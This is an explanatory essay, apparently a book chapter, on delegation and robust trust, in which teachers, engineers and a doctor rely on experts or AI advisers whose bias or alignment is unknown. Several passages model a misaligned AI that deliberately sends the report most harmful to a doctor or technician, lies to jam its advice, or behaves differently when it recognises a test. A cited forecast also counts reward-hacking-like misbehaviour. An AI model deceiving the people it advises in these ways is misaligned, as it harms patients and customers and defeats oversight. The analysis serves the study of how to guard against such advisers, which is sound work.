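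His loss is the sum of the squared differences between the marks he gives and the marks he would like to give. Leniency adds 2,400 to this loss whichever order he puts the students in, so it can't affect his choice. His loss is 2,040 higher if he puts them in the wrong order, just as it is for an unbiased teacher.

The same holds for every teacher with increasing differences. If a weaker student has the higher of two grades, swapping the grades changes the teacher's payoff by the left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side, which is never negative. So no ranking is better for him than the honest one, whatever grades are on the list.

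Giving the teacher more freedom, for example by letting him choose between a strict list and a generous one, wouldn't improve the school's worst case. One possible teacher cares so much about high marks that he would pick the generous list for any class. The school would learn nothing from his choice, and it could have imposed the generous list itself. Frankel extends this argument to every rule, including rules that use lotteries. If the teacher's possible preferences include such extreme ones, no rule has a better worst case than the best fixed list. Bonuses wouldn't help either, because a righteous teacher would ignore them and an apathetic one would put the bonus ahead of the students.

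A fixed list may also encourage the people he judges to work harder. Frankel takes their quality as given, but Letina, Liu and Netzer find that a contest can keep workers motivated even when the reviewer may be lenient.

### How much the ranking tells the school

Suppose that n students have independent abilities, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the school's loss for each student is the squared difference between grade and ability. The best grade for each rank is then the average ability of students at that rank, which statisticians call the expected order statistic. For the j-th weakest student, it is j/(n + 1). Two students get 1/3 and 2/3, the marks of 33 and 67 in the example, and 29 students get grades from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps.

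The remaining error comes from the variation in ability at each rank. For the j-th weakest student, the variance is

j(n + 1 − j) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

The sum of j(n + 1 − j) over all ranks is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Dividing the total variance by n gives a mean squared error per student of 1/(6(n + 1)).

| Students | Mean squared error | Typical error, in marks out of 100 | Share of the possible gain |
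|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 29 | 0% |
| 2 | 1/18 | 24 | 33% |
| 9 | 1/60 | 13 | 80% |
| 29 | 1/180 | 7 | 93% |
| 99 | 1/600 | 4 | 98% |

The last column rates the list on a scale where giving everyone 50 marks scores 0% and giving everyone exactly the right mark scores 100%. A single student always gets 50, so the school makes no use of what the teacher knows. In a class of 29, the school learns nearly everything he knows from his ranking.

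If the teacher graded freely and added b to every mark, the school's loss would be b². For 29 students, the list is therefore better only if he would be more than about 7.5 marks too generous or too harsh. A school that knew its teachers' biases never exceeded five marks should let them grade freely. The list has the best worst case because the school can't rule out much larger biases.

The figures in the table also depend on the students' abilities being independent. If everyone in a class were equally able, the school would learn nothing from a ranking and would lose 1/12 per student, whatever the class size. The teacher might know that this year's class was exceptional, but he couldn't report that in a ranking.

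*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who knows the expert's bias, which is the same for each decision, but knows nothing about how the states are distributed or related. No rule that links the decisions gives her a better worst case than treating each one separately. In the paper's worst case, the state is the same in every decision, as in a class of equally able students. A school therefore needs to know something about its classes before it uses a grading curve, even if it knows very little about its teachers.

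### When the school knows more about the bias

Suppose the school knows that the teacher wants to add the same number of marks, λ, to every student's grade, but doesn't know λ, which could be any size, positive or negative. His squared loss is the school's loss, minus 2λ times the total of all the marks, plus an amount he can't influence. If the school fixes the total, his leniency doesn't affect his choices. The school can therefore let him give any marks he likes as long as the class average is 50.

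He then raises or lowers every student's true mark by the same amount to reach that average. The only error left is the difference between the class's average ability and 50, and the mean squared error falls to 1/(12n). With 29 students, the typical error is 5.4 marks instead of 7.5. This assumes that he can give a few marks below 0 or above 100. Frankel proves that no other rule has a better worst case against this kind of bias.

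The fixed average fails with a teacher who dislikes giving students different marks, since he could meet it by giving everyone 50. If the school suspects that he shifts all the marks and also shrinks or stretches the differences between them, it can fix both the average and the spread. The fixed list determines the whole distribution of grades, so it works against the widest range of biases but leaves the teacher the least freedom.

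A teacher who must grade each student before seeing the next can't rank the whole class, but he can cross grades off a list as he uses them. For two students, the best list is 37.5 and 62.5, which achieves 19% of the possible gain, compared with 33% when he sees both students first. Increasing differences are no longer enough to align him with the school, because he now has to compare a student he has seen with one he hasn't. He and the school might disagree about whether to give a middling student the high grade or save it for the next one. Frankel therefore assumes quadratic losses here, under which both sides care only about a student's expected ability.

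### Teachers who defeat the list

A teacher who wanted weaker students to get the higher grades would not have increasing differences, and the list would not protect the school from him. If he reversed the ranking of 29 students, the typical error would be 56 marks, about twice the error from giving everyone 50. In the illustration, if one teacher in four did this, the list would on average be no better than giving everyone 50, whatever the class size. Moving every grade on the list halfway towards 50 would still help, reducing the school's loss from 0.083 to 0.064 for a class of 29.

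An indifferent teacher is probably a more common problem. He technically has increasing differences, because the inequality allows both sides to be equal. Frankel assumes that a teacher with several equally good options picks the one the school prefers, so in the model an indifferent teacher ranks the students carefully. But although the list removes a teacher's reason to distort the ranking, it doesn't give an indifferent one a reason to read the essays. If he handed out the 29 grades at random, the typical error would be 40 marks.

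The model also assumes that the teacher applies the same standards to every student. In the example with two students, suppose the weaker one is his nephew and the teacher cares mostly about getting the nephew a 70. He will then give his nephew the 67 and the better student the 33. With a fixed average of 50, he could give his nephew 70 and the better student 30.

### When only the expert's favourite action is known

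The school didn't know which grades the teacher would like to give. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) instead considers a principal who knows exactly what the expert would like in each state, but not what he would choose if he couldn't have it. For example, the town treasurer may know that her engineer always wants to spend £50,000 more than a bridge needs. The earlier calculations also assumed that he would take the nearest permitted sum if his favourite was unavailable, but he might hate underspending so much that he would rather spend far more than his favourite sum than slightly less.

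Like Holmström, Alonso and colleagues assume that the principal has a probability distribution over the states. The expert's favourite action changes continuously with the state, and he likes an action less the further it lies from his favourite along any straight line. For the principal, an action between two others is at least as good as the worse of the two. She chooses a set of actions to permit and judges it by her expected payoff if the expert's preferences are the worst for her that fit what she knows.

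Under these assumptions, filling a gap in the permitted set never makes her worst case worse. If the expert's favourite action lies in the gap, he might choose either end instead, and she has to allow for the worse one. If she fills the gap, he takes his favourite, which lies between the two ends and so is no worse for her than the worse end. Some convex set therefore always has the best worst case. A convex set contains every point on the line between any two of its members, so for a single number, such as a sum of money, it is an interval.

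Jia's menu of just £400,000 and £900,000 shows the risk of leaving a gap between the permitted amounts. It worked perfectly only because the engineer, who wanted £500,000 for the cheaper half of the bridges, took £400,000. An engineer who can't bear to underspend would take £900,000 instead, and the treasurer's average loss would be 0.125. If she also allowed every amount in between, her loss would be 0.005 whatever the engineer's preferences.

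She can predict what he will do under a simple cap, because an engineer who wants more than the cap allows will always choose the cap. The best interval is the same as in Holmström's model, so her £950,000 limit still guarantees the loss of 0.0023 that she expected when she fully knew his preferences.

The default and gap that He and colleagues recommend are less secure, because they were designed for a principal who fully knows the expert's preferences. At the lowest state, the expert's ideal action can lie exactly halfway between the default and the nearest action above the gap, so the expert stays at the default only if he dislikes falling short of that ideal no more than overshooting it.

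Limits are riskier when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a surveyor chooses the site of a fire station in a round town of radius 10 kilometres. He and the council always agree on the direction from the centre, but the council wants the station only three quarters as far out as he does. His favourite site is equally likely to be at any distance up to 10 kilometres. If he always took the permitted site nearest his favourite, the council would minimise its expected squared loss by keeping him within 6 kilometres of the centre.

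But if the council doesn't know how he trades distance against direction, the limit can lead to a worse site than no limit would. When he wants a site on the edge of town, he might choose one up to 53 degrees off course. That site could be 6.2 kilometres from the one the council wants, whereas his favourite is 2.5 kilometres from it. Alonso and colleagues prove that the council should either give him complete freedom or choose the site itself. Freedom is better if the council wants to go more than half as far as he does. They also find that an expert who agrees with the principal on enough dimensions should have full freedom on every dimension, because restricting him where they disagree could distort his choices where they agree.

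This result applies to grading too. If the school knew each teacher's favourite grades but not how he would trade one student's grade against another's, fixing the class average or the whole list of grades would have a worse guarantee than choosing the grades without him. Every teacher whose favourite grades broke the limit would have to change some of them, and he might do so at any student's expense, as the uncle did. Frankel's rules avoid this problem only because he assumes that the teacher cares about all the students in the same way.

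## A doctor and an AI that is either truthful or adversarial

Frankel's school didn't know its teacher's bias, but it could assume that he never preferred to give weaker students the higher grades. But a doctor who asks an AI about an x-ray may have no idea what it will report, or why, if it is misaligned. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin assume that she knows how likely the AI is to be truthful, but nothing about what it does otherwise.

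In the model, the state is one of a finite number of possibilities, such as "sick" and "healthy". The AI has some evidence about the state and forms a belief, which gives each possibility a probability. The doctor has other evidence, for example from talking to the patient. Given the state, the two sets of evidence are independent. With probability α, the AI is aligned and reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it can report any belief, and it can use what it knows about the patient to choose a harmful one.

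The doctor chooses a rule, σ, that fixes what she will do for every combination of a report and her own evidence. She gives each rule the score

V(σ) = α × (expected payoff if the AI is truthful) + (1 − α) × (expected payoff under the most harmful way of misreporting)

and picks the rule with the highest score. This is Hurwicz's weighted sum again.

### The decision she faces

The paper's main example is medical triage. Half of all patients are sick, and the doctor decides whether to send each one for further tests. She gains 1 if she tests a sick patient or doesn't test a healthy one, and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is her chance of making the right decision. The AI estimates the probability that the patient is sick as μ from the x-ray alone, and the doctor estimates it as θ from her own evidence alone. Each estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

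If she knew μ, she would combine it with θ by Bayes' rule and order tests whenever θ was at least 1 − μ. For example, when the AI's belief is 70%, she should test if her own evidence puts the probability at 30% or more. A report therefore moves the cut-off she applies to her own evidence.

Without the AI, her cut-off is 50% and she is right about 75% of patients. If she believes every report, she is right about 83% of patients when the AI is truthful but only 25% when it is adversarial, because an adversarial AI reports 0% for every patient who is probably sick and 100% for every patient who is probably healthy.

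### Trust regions and the distance between beliefs

A *trust region strategy* starts from a set of beliefs, T. If the AI reports a belief inside T, the doctor takes it at face value, combines it with her own evidence and chooses the best action. If the AI reports a belief outside T, she acts as if it had reported the closest belief inside T.

"Closest" here means closest in payoff. Let U(m) be the indirect payoff function, the best expected payoff she can reach when m is the correct belief to draw from the AI's evidence. The *Bregman distance* between m and another belief m′ is

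D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′)·(m − m′),

where ∇U is the gradient of U, or simply its slope when there are two states. In words, the distance is what she loses by acting on m′ when m is correct. On a graph, U is a curve that bends upwards. The straight line that touches it at m′ shows what the response suited to m′ would earn at every other belief. The Bregman distance is the height of the curve above that line at m.

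In the triage example, U(m) = ¾ + (m − ½)², and the distance is (m − m′)². If the correct belief is 90% and the doctor acts on 64%, she loses 0.26², or about 0.07. That is about seven more wrong decisions per hundred patients.

The distance from m to m′ can differ from the distance from m′ to m. Suppose testing a sick patient is worth 10 instead of 1. The doctor then loses 0.28 if she acts on 50% when the correct belief is 10%, but she loses 0.81 if she acts on 10% when the correct belief is 50%, because she misses more sick patients.

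### Why every optimal rule has this form

Dworczak and Smolin prove that any optimal rule is equivalent to a trust region strategy, meaning that both lead to the same actions with the same probabilities. They treat the rule as a list of responses, each triggered by certain reports. Each response is a complete plan for how the doctor uses her own evidence, such as "test if θ is at least 36%".

Some responses are never worth having on the list. If the doctor tossed a coin, she would be right about half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. With a cut-off of 50%, she would be right about three quarters of each, so the cut-off does better whatever the AI does. More generally, if a response isn't best at any belief, another response beats it in every state, so she can leave it out.

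An adversarial AI can send any report, so it can trigger any response on the doctor's list. The harm it can do therefore depends on which responses are on the list, not on which reports trigger them. If her cut-offs range from 36% to 64% and the patient is probably sick, an adversary will send whichever report makes her use 64%.

Once she has settled on a list, she can therefore assign reports to responses as if the AI were certain to be truthful. She should answer each report with the response on the list that would be best if the report were true. If the list contains the ideal response to a report, she takes the report at face value. If it doesn't, she uses the response with the smallest loss, which is the one for the closest belief in the trust region.

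The doctor therefore responds to her suspicion only by shortening the list. She never gains by distorting how she uses her own evidence, for instance by demanding more proof of sickness than any belief about the x-ray could justify.

### Why the region is connected but not always convex

Suppose the trust region consisted of two separate pieces, and the doctor tossed a coin to choose between the responses that go with one belief from each piece. For any patient, she would do at least as well on average as with the worse response, which an adversary could already trigger. She can therefore add any response that does at least as well as the coin toss for every patient, without giving the adversary a new way to hurt her. When the AI is truthful, the extra responses can only help. Dworczak and Smolin show that the beliefs that go with these extra responses link the two pieces, so the region can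 always be connected.

A connected region is an interval when there are two states, but with three or more, the path between two of its points need not be straight. For example, suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, and the doctor has no evidence of her own. She can give a drug for A, a drug for B, or both together, which would be dangerous if the patient has C.

| Treatment | Payoff if A | Payoff if B | Payoff if C |
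|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both drugs | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2 |

The doctor might trust a report of "80% A, 10% B, 10% C" and another of "10% A, 80% B, 10% C". Halfway between them is "45% A, 45% B, 10% C". If that report were true, her best choice would be to give both drugs, with an expected payoff of 0.52 against 0.45 for either drug alone. But an adversary that knew the patient had C would send this report, and she would lose 2 by giving both drugs. Suppose the AI's true belief is equally likely to be any of these three distributions or certainty that the patient has C. Then she should never give both drugs unless α is above about 97%.

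If α is between 50% and 97%, her trust region includes every belief at which a single drug is best and has a gap around the halfway report. Beliefs that give C more weight, such as "40% A, 40% B, 20% C", still connect the two trusted beliefs.

The permitted sets that Alonso and colleagues studied could always be convex, because an expert with a known favourite action would use any new action only to get that favourite. This reasoning doesn't apply to an adversary, which has no favourite action and uses whatever hurts the doctor most.

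An adversary never needs to report a belief from the interior of the region, because one on the boundary does more harm. The doctor can therefore also trust any belief that trusted beliefs completely surround. In one fully symmetric case that Dworczak and Smolin solve, the region is a ball, and the adversary reports the point on the surface directly opposite its true belief.

### Where the limits fall

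In the triage example, the region is an interval from a lower limit, ℓ, to an upper limit. A misaligned AI makes the doctor act on whichever limit is further from its true belief. When the stakes are equal, it reports low if the patient is probably sick and high if the patient is probably healthy.

As with the cap on the analyst's praise, each limit must equal the average true belief behind the reports it affects. Truthful AIs send reports below ℓ with probability αℓ, and their average belief is ℓ/2. Misaligned AIs send them with probability (1 − α)/2, and their true beliefs, which lie between 50% and 100%, average ¾. Therefore

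αℓ × ℓ/2 + (1 − α)/2 × ¾ = ℓ × [αℓ + (1 − α)/2].

This simplifies to αℓ² + (1 − α)ℓ − ¾(1 − α) = 0, and the positive solution is

ℓ = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α).

By symmetry, the upper limit is 1 − ℓ. The formula holds when α is above one half. When α is one half or less, the region shrinks to the prior belief of 50% and the doctor ignores the AI.

| α | Reports she takes at face value | Right if the AI is truthful | Right if it is adversarial | Right overall | Right overall if she believes everything |
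|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 45% to 55% | 77.3% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.90 | 24% to 76% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 83.3% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

On her own, the doctor is right about 75% of patients. If α is between 50% and 86%, believing everything the AI reports is worse than having no AI, but clipping its reports is better. When α is 99%, clipping adds less than one correct decision per thousand patients.

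The possibility that the AI is adversarial sharply limits how much its report can sway the doctor. Even when nine in ten AIs are truthful, she treats a report of 99% as 76%. When only three in four are truthful, the most alarming report lowers her cut-off for ordering tests from 50% to 36%, so she still won't order them if her own estimate is below 36%.

The doctor can partially trust the AI because her own evidence gives her a range of cut-offs to choose from. If she had no evidence of her own and only these two actions, she would generally have to follow the AI completely or ignore it, as the next section explains.

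Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals often use imaging AI as a second reader or to decide which patients to see first, and rarely let it decide alone. That fits their rule, although hospitals have other reasons for keeping a doctor in charge, including legal ones.

### Why she doesn't need to bind herself

Suppose α is 0.75 and the AI reports 90%. The doctor had planned to treat such a report as 64%, but she might be tempted to change her mind when she sees it. Whether she should depends on how she thinks misaligned AIs behave.

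Dworczak and Smolin show that misaligned AIs can spread their reports so that her plan is also what Bayes' rule recommends. In one such pattern, 40% of all reports of 90% come from misaligned AIs, and only 25% of the patients behind those are sick. Among all patients with a report of 90%, the proportion who are sick is therefore

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64%.

A report of 70% comes from a misaligned AI only 13% of the time, and a report of 99% does 47% of the time, but in both cases the doctor should again assign a probability of 64%. Misaligned AIs send no reports between 36% and 64%, so she can take those at face value. She would follow this plan even without committing to it in advance, because it is her best response to each report.

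This result rests on a minimax theorem. The doctor and the adversary are in a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one gains the other loses. If the AI can hold only finitely many beliefs and the doctor's evidence can take only finitely many forms, she can guarantee as much by choosing her rule first as by choosing it after learning the adversary's strategy. In the triage example, the AI's belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The paper instead constructs the adversary's strategy explicitly.

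The theorem doesn't imply that clipping is the best response to every misaligned AI. Suppose misaligned AIs reported 100% for every patient who was probably healthy. Against a doctor who clips, they would do as much harm as before. But if she knew they did this, she would take a report of 90% at face value, since only truthful AIs would send it. She has a reason to clip that report only if she thinks misaligned AIs might send it too.

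Statisticians have known a similar result since *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965), which studied how to test one hypothesis against another when the data may not come exactly from either of the assumed distributions. The usual test multiplies likelihood ratios, so one extreme observation can decide the outcome. Huber's test clips the ratios to limit how much any observation can count in either direction. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the clipped test has the best worst-case performance, and that it is also the usual test between the two *least favourable* distributions that the contamination allows. Those distributions correspond to the well-chosen adversary in the doctor's problem.

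### Why commitment mattered for the treasurer

Dworczak and Smolin conclude that commitment has no value to the doctor. An adversarial AI gains only when she loses, so she has nothing to offer it. Commitment was very valuable to the town treasurer because her interests partly overlapped with the engineer's, and both could gain from a deal.

*Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) also finds that, in its model of an expert with a known bias, the principal almost always gains from commitment. In its example, a chief executive mainly wants the right budget for the first of two divisions, while a manager mainly wants the right total for both. The chief executive does much better by promising to follow the manager's advice on the first division and to leave the second's budget at its default, whatever the manager says.

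The treasurer needed only an upper limit because the engineer always wanted to spend more, but the doctor needs limits at both ends because an adversarial AI may push in either direction. Without commitment, the engineer's advice was vague across the whole range, while the AI's reports stay exact in the middle and lose detail only at the extremes.

Jia showed that even the best kind of limit for the treasurer depended on how common each level of need was. With two states, the doctor's trust region is an interval for any distribution of the AI's beliefs, but she must know the distribution to find the interval's endpoints.

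### When a sick patient matters more

Missing a sick patient is usually worse than testing a healthy one. Suppose the doctor gains r for testing a sick patient, where r is more than 1, and still gains 1 for sparing a healthy one. Her indirect payoff function becomes

U(m) = rm + (1 − m)²/(rm + 1 − m).

(The formula printed in the March 2026 version contains a slip, because it gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1 when the x-ray proves that the patient is healthy. The paper's conclusions still follow from the corrected formula.)

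The curvature of U measures how sensitive her decision is to a small change in belief. Here it is 2r²/(1 + (r − 1)m)³, which falls as m rises. If the x-ray suggests that the patient is sick, she will order tests almost regardless of her own evidence, so raising the AI's report from 70% to 80% changes few decisions. But a low report can lead her to skip a test that a sick patient needs.

An adversary will therefore send low reports more often. If r is 10 and α is 0.9, it sends one for every patient whose true probability of being sick is above 40%, instead of 50%. Since more of the low reports are then false, the doctor has to raise her lower limit. Fewer of the high reports are false, so she can raise her upper limit too. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the trust region always shifts towards beliefs at which the decision is less sensitive to information.

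The shift is small in this example. With α at 0.9, raising r from 1 to 10 moves the region from 24%–76% to 25%–77%. Even if r grew without limit, the region would move no further than about 25%–78%.

Clipping itself matters much more. Suppose r is 10. Without the AI, the doctor would order tests if her own evidence put the probability of sickness at 9% or more. If the AI reports a probability of only 1% and she believes it, this cut-off rises to 91%. If she clips the report to 25%, the cut-off is 23%.

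### If she is wrong about the AI

The doctor needs to know α, but no direct measurement of it exists. The closest substitute is a forecast of how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour called "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2.

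Errors of this size could matter to the doctor. Suppose she thinks that 1% of AIs are misaligned and takes reports between 8% and 92% at face value. If the true figure is 5%, in the worst case she is still right for 81.0% of patients, compared with 81.2% if she had used the best limits. If the true figure is 21%, in the worst case she is right for 73.5%, compared with 77.3% with the best limits, and she would have done better with no AI. The comparison with the forecasts is loose, because a count of particular kinds of misbehaviour is not the probability that an AI's advice is hostile.

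Tests before release may also mislead her. An AI that recognises a test may behave well to pass it, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may instead behave worse than in real use if it thinks its actions have no consequences.

Any rule does at least as well with a truthful AI as with an adversarial one, so a higher α never hurts the doctor. If she knows only that α is at least 0.9, she should use the limits for 0.9, and she will get at least the payoff they guarantee.

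She also needs to know how often a truthful AI would hold each belief. Suppose α is 0.8. If truthful AIs always knew for certain whether the patient was sick, her upper limit would be 80%, as in the opening illustration with two states. If their beliefs were spread evenly, her upper limit would be 67%, because truthful AIs would rarely be nearly certain, and a report of near-certainty would be more suspicious. A doctor who moved to a hospital with clearer x-rays or different patients would have to recalculate her limits.

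The assumption of independent evidence can also easily fail. If the doctor has looked at the same x-ray as the AI, combining its report with her own impression counts part of the evidence twice. The model also excludes a well-meaning but overconfident AI, because in the model an aligned AI's beliefs are always justified by its evidence.

### If misaligned AIs are careless instead of hostile

The most obvious objection is that few misaligned AIs would choose the most harmful report for every patient. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked several models each question many times and split their errors into a consistent part, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and an inconsistent part, as when its answers differ each time. The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Hägele and colleagues expect capable AIs to cause something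 like industrial accidents more often than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, where the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone. It makes random failure more plausible but doesn't rule out deliberate deception. The effect of model size also varied between experiments.

We can calculate how much the doctor loses by being cautious if misaligned AIs merely report at random. If she knew they did, she would move every report 1 − α of the way towards 50%. With α at 0.75, she would treat a report of 90% as 80%.

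| Rule, with α = 0.75 | Right overall if misaligned AIs report at random | Right overall if they are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Clip reports at 36% and 64% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Move every report a quarter of the way to 50% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| Believe everything | 79.2% | 68.8% |

Clipping leads her to make about one fewer correct decision per hundred patients if misaligned AIs are random, and four more if they are adversarial. Of the ways of using the AI listed in the table, only clipping beats ignoring the AI in both cases.

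A misaligned AI that was predictably wrong would do even less harm, because the doctor could correct for its errors. In an experiment in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a system that learned from several experts reversed the judgments of one who was always wrong. When that expert was wrong at random only a quarter or half of the time, the system gave his judgments less weight instead of reversing them.

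Dworczak and Smolin reply that their criterion reflects ignorance about the form misalignment takes, not a belief in malice. They add that the model can also apply literally when an enemy may intercept and change messages between allies.

The reply justifies the criterion for a doctor who knows nothing about how the AI fails. It is less convincing if she has evidence like that of Hägele and colleagues, because using the criterion would mean ignoring it. Herrmann and colleagues instead assume that the principal maximises her expected payoff, which requires her to assign probabilities to the AI's motives. They concede that real AI systems seldom behave like the consistent maximisers in their model.

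The doctor can also combine the two approaches, assigning probabilities to the failures she understands and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose 75% of AIs are truthful, 20% report at random, and she can't predict what the remaining 5% will do. Her best rule is then to move every report about a fifth of the way towards 50% and clip the result at 25% and 75%. This range is much wider than the 36% to 64% she would use if she assumed the worst of every AI that wasn't truthful.

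## How much alignment makes advice worth using

When α is one half or less, the doctor's trust region shrinks to her prior belief and she ignores the AI. In other problems, the probability of alignment needed to make advice worth using can be higher or lower than one half, depending on what the expert might know and what the principal can do with that knowledge.

### How a misaligned expert jams his own reports

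Suppose a machine has stopped because one of its parts failed. All the parts are equally likely to be the cause, and a technician has time to replace only one. A diagnostic AI knows which part failed. With probability 0.4 it is aligned and names that part. Otherwise it may name any part.

If the machine has two parts, a misaligned AI can make the advice worthless by lying just often enough. In the opening illustration, it does this by naming the wrong part five times in six. Since the AI is aligned with probability 0.4, it names the right part with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

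A misaligned expert can sometimes lie in a way that leaves the principal with her prior belief whatever she hears. Dworczak and Smolin call this *jamming*, and they define *minimal viable alignment* as the highest probability that the expert is aligned at which a misaligned expert can still jam his reports completely. Below that level, no rule for using the advice can help her in the worst case, but above it the reports contain some information however he lies.

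Suppose the machine has three parts. The AI's reports would be uninformative if they named the right part only one time in three, but aligned AIs alone bring that rate to 40%. The most a misaligned AI can do is always avoid the right part and pick one of the other two at random.

| Part that failed | AI names A | AI names B | AI names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% |
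| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Whichever of the three parts the AI names, that part has a 40% chance of being the faulty one, and each of the others has a 30% chance. The technician therefore does better to replace the named part than to guess, which would be right 33% of the time. If there were ten parts and the AI were still right 40% of the time, guessing would be right only 10% of the time.

More parts help her because they make each lie less informative. With two parts, a lie points to the right part by elimination, so lies can cancel out truthful reports, whereas with three, a lie still leaves two parts that could be the right one.

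### Why the threshold depends on the number of beliefs

The table also shows how to find the threshold in general. Let K be the number of different beliefs the expert might hold, which is three here. Let B be the table of how often a misaligned expert sends each report for each belief, and let I be the same table for an aligned expert, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The principal faces the mixture

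M = αI + (1 − α)B.

The reports reveal nothing about the expert's belief only if every row of M is the same. In that case, the diagonal has the same entries as any row, so it also adds up to 1. But each diagonal entry is at least α, because an aligned expert always reports his true belief. Complete jamming therefore requires Kα ≤ 1. With three parts and α at 0.4, the diagonal adds up to at least 1.2, so the rows can't all be the same.

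If α is 1/K or less, the misaligned expert can make his reports uninformative by making every entry of M equal to 1/K. To do this with three parts and α at 0.3, he would name the right part one time in 21.

A misaligned expert only needs to hide the state, though, and he may be able to do that without completely hiding his belief. He has to hide his belief completely if his possible beliefs are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Dworczak and Smolin prove that minimal viable alignment is then exactly 1/K. For any expert with some information about N possible states, they prove that minimal viable alignment lies between 1/N and 1/2 and can take any value in that range.

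The AI's beliefs needn't be accurate for the threshold to be one third. Suppose the AI can at best say that one part is 50% likely to have failed and the other two 25% each. The threshold stays the same, but the advice is worth less above it. With α at 0.4, the technician would be right only 35% of the time if she followed it.

The kind of question the expert answers matters more. Suppose instead that the AI runs one of two tests, chosen at random, and reports which test it ran and the result. The first test is always positive if part A has failed, and gives a false alarm one time in four otherwise. A positive result raises the probability that A failed to 67%, and a negative result rules it out. The second test does the same for part B. The machine still has three parts, but a misaligned AI can reverse the result. If the AI is misaligned half of the time, a reported positive is as likely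 to be false as true, and the technician learns nothing. The threshold is therefore one half, as it would be for a machine with two parts.

These two tests can produce four beliefs, which form opposite pairs that average to the prior. The same is true of the ball-shaped trust region, the case Dworczak and Smolin solve, where the threshold is also one half for any number of states.

The threshold is at most one half, because a misaligned expert can't be more informative than an aligned one. Truthful reports occur with different frequencies in any two states, and to hide which state it is, the misaligned expert must create the opposite difference. Since the expert is aligned with probability α, the misaligned expert's difference must be α/(1 − α) times as large as the truthful one. But he knows no more than an aligned expert would, so he can't make his reports differ more between the two states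 than truthful reports do. He can therefore hide the state only if α/(1 − α) is at most 1, which means α is at most one half.

### When she can only say yes or no

Even above the threshold, Dworczak and Smolin's result guarantees that advice benefits the principal only if every small change in her belief is worth something to her. That was true of the doctor, who could adjust the cut-off she applied to her own evidence. The condition fails if the principal has only two actions and no evidence of her own.

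Suppose a bank manager has to grant or refuse each loan application but knows nothing about the applicants. Half of them would repay, earning the bank £6,000 each, and half would default, losing it £4,000 each. An AI knows which applicants would repay.

Let G be the average gain per applicant from lending only to those the AI believes are worth lending to, and L the average loss from lending only to the rest. In thousands of pounds, G is 3 and L is 2. If she follows a truthful AI, she gains G. If she follows an adversarial one, it approves only the defaulters and she loses L. Her worst-case payoff from following the AI is therefore

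αG − (1 − α)L.

She could also refuse everyone and get 0, or lend to everyone and get G − L. Following the AI beats refusing everyone if α is above L/(L + G), and it beats lending to everyone if α is above G/(L + G). To beat both, α must be above

max(L, G)/(L + G),

which is 3/5, or 0.6.

She can't gain by following the AI only some of the time. Suppose she lends with probability h after a favourable report and with a lower probability, l, after an unfavourable one. Her worst-case payoff is

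h[αG − (1 − α)L] + l[(1 − α)G − αL].

This changes linearly with h and with l, so her best policy is always an extreme one, which means lending to everyone, refusing everyone, or doing exactly what the AI recommends. With α at 0.5, she can guarantee at most £1,000 per applicant, by lending to everyone, but raising α to 0.7 increases that to £1,500, by following the AI.

If α is 0.55, a misaligned AI can't completely jam its reports, but they are still useless to her. In the worst case, an unfavourable report raises the probability of default from 50% to 55%, and she should refuse a loan only if it is above 60%. Once α passes 0.6, an unfavourable report is just strong enough for her to refuse outright, as she would if she were certain that the applicant would default.

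The threshold also depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a truthful AI is right about only 70% of applicants. G falls to 1.5 and L to 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.75. The difference G − L stays the same because it is the average gain from lending to everyone, here £1,000. As accuracy falls, G therefore grows relative to L, and she needs to trust the AI more before its advice can change her decision. If it is right about 60% of applicants or fewer, she should lend to everyone even if she is certain that it is aligned.

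When there are only two actions, the threshold is at least one half, however many states there are. The technician with three parts could use an AI aligned with probability 0.4 because she could choose which of the three to replace. If her only choice were whether to replace part A, she would gain nothing from its advice.

### What an intermediate response adds

Clipping a report is useful only if the principal can do something between following it completely and ignoring it. Suppose the bank manager can also offer a smaller, secured loan, which earns £4,000 if the applicant repays and loses £1,000 if he defaults. With α at 0.7, her options include the following.

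| Rule | Average if the AI is truthful | Average if it is adversarial | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan for everyone | £1,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Full loan if the AI approves, refuse otherwise | £3,000 | −£2,000 | £1,500 |
| Full loan if the AI approves, secured loan otherwise | £2,500 | £0 | £1,750 |

The last rule is a form of clipping, because she acts on an unfavourable report but less strongly than she would if she fully believed it. If α rose above 0.8, she would refuse those applicants altogether.

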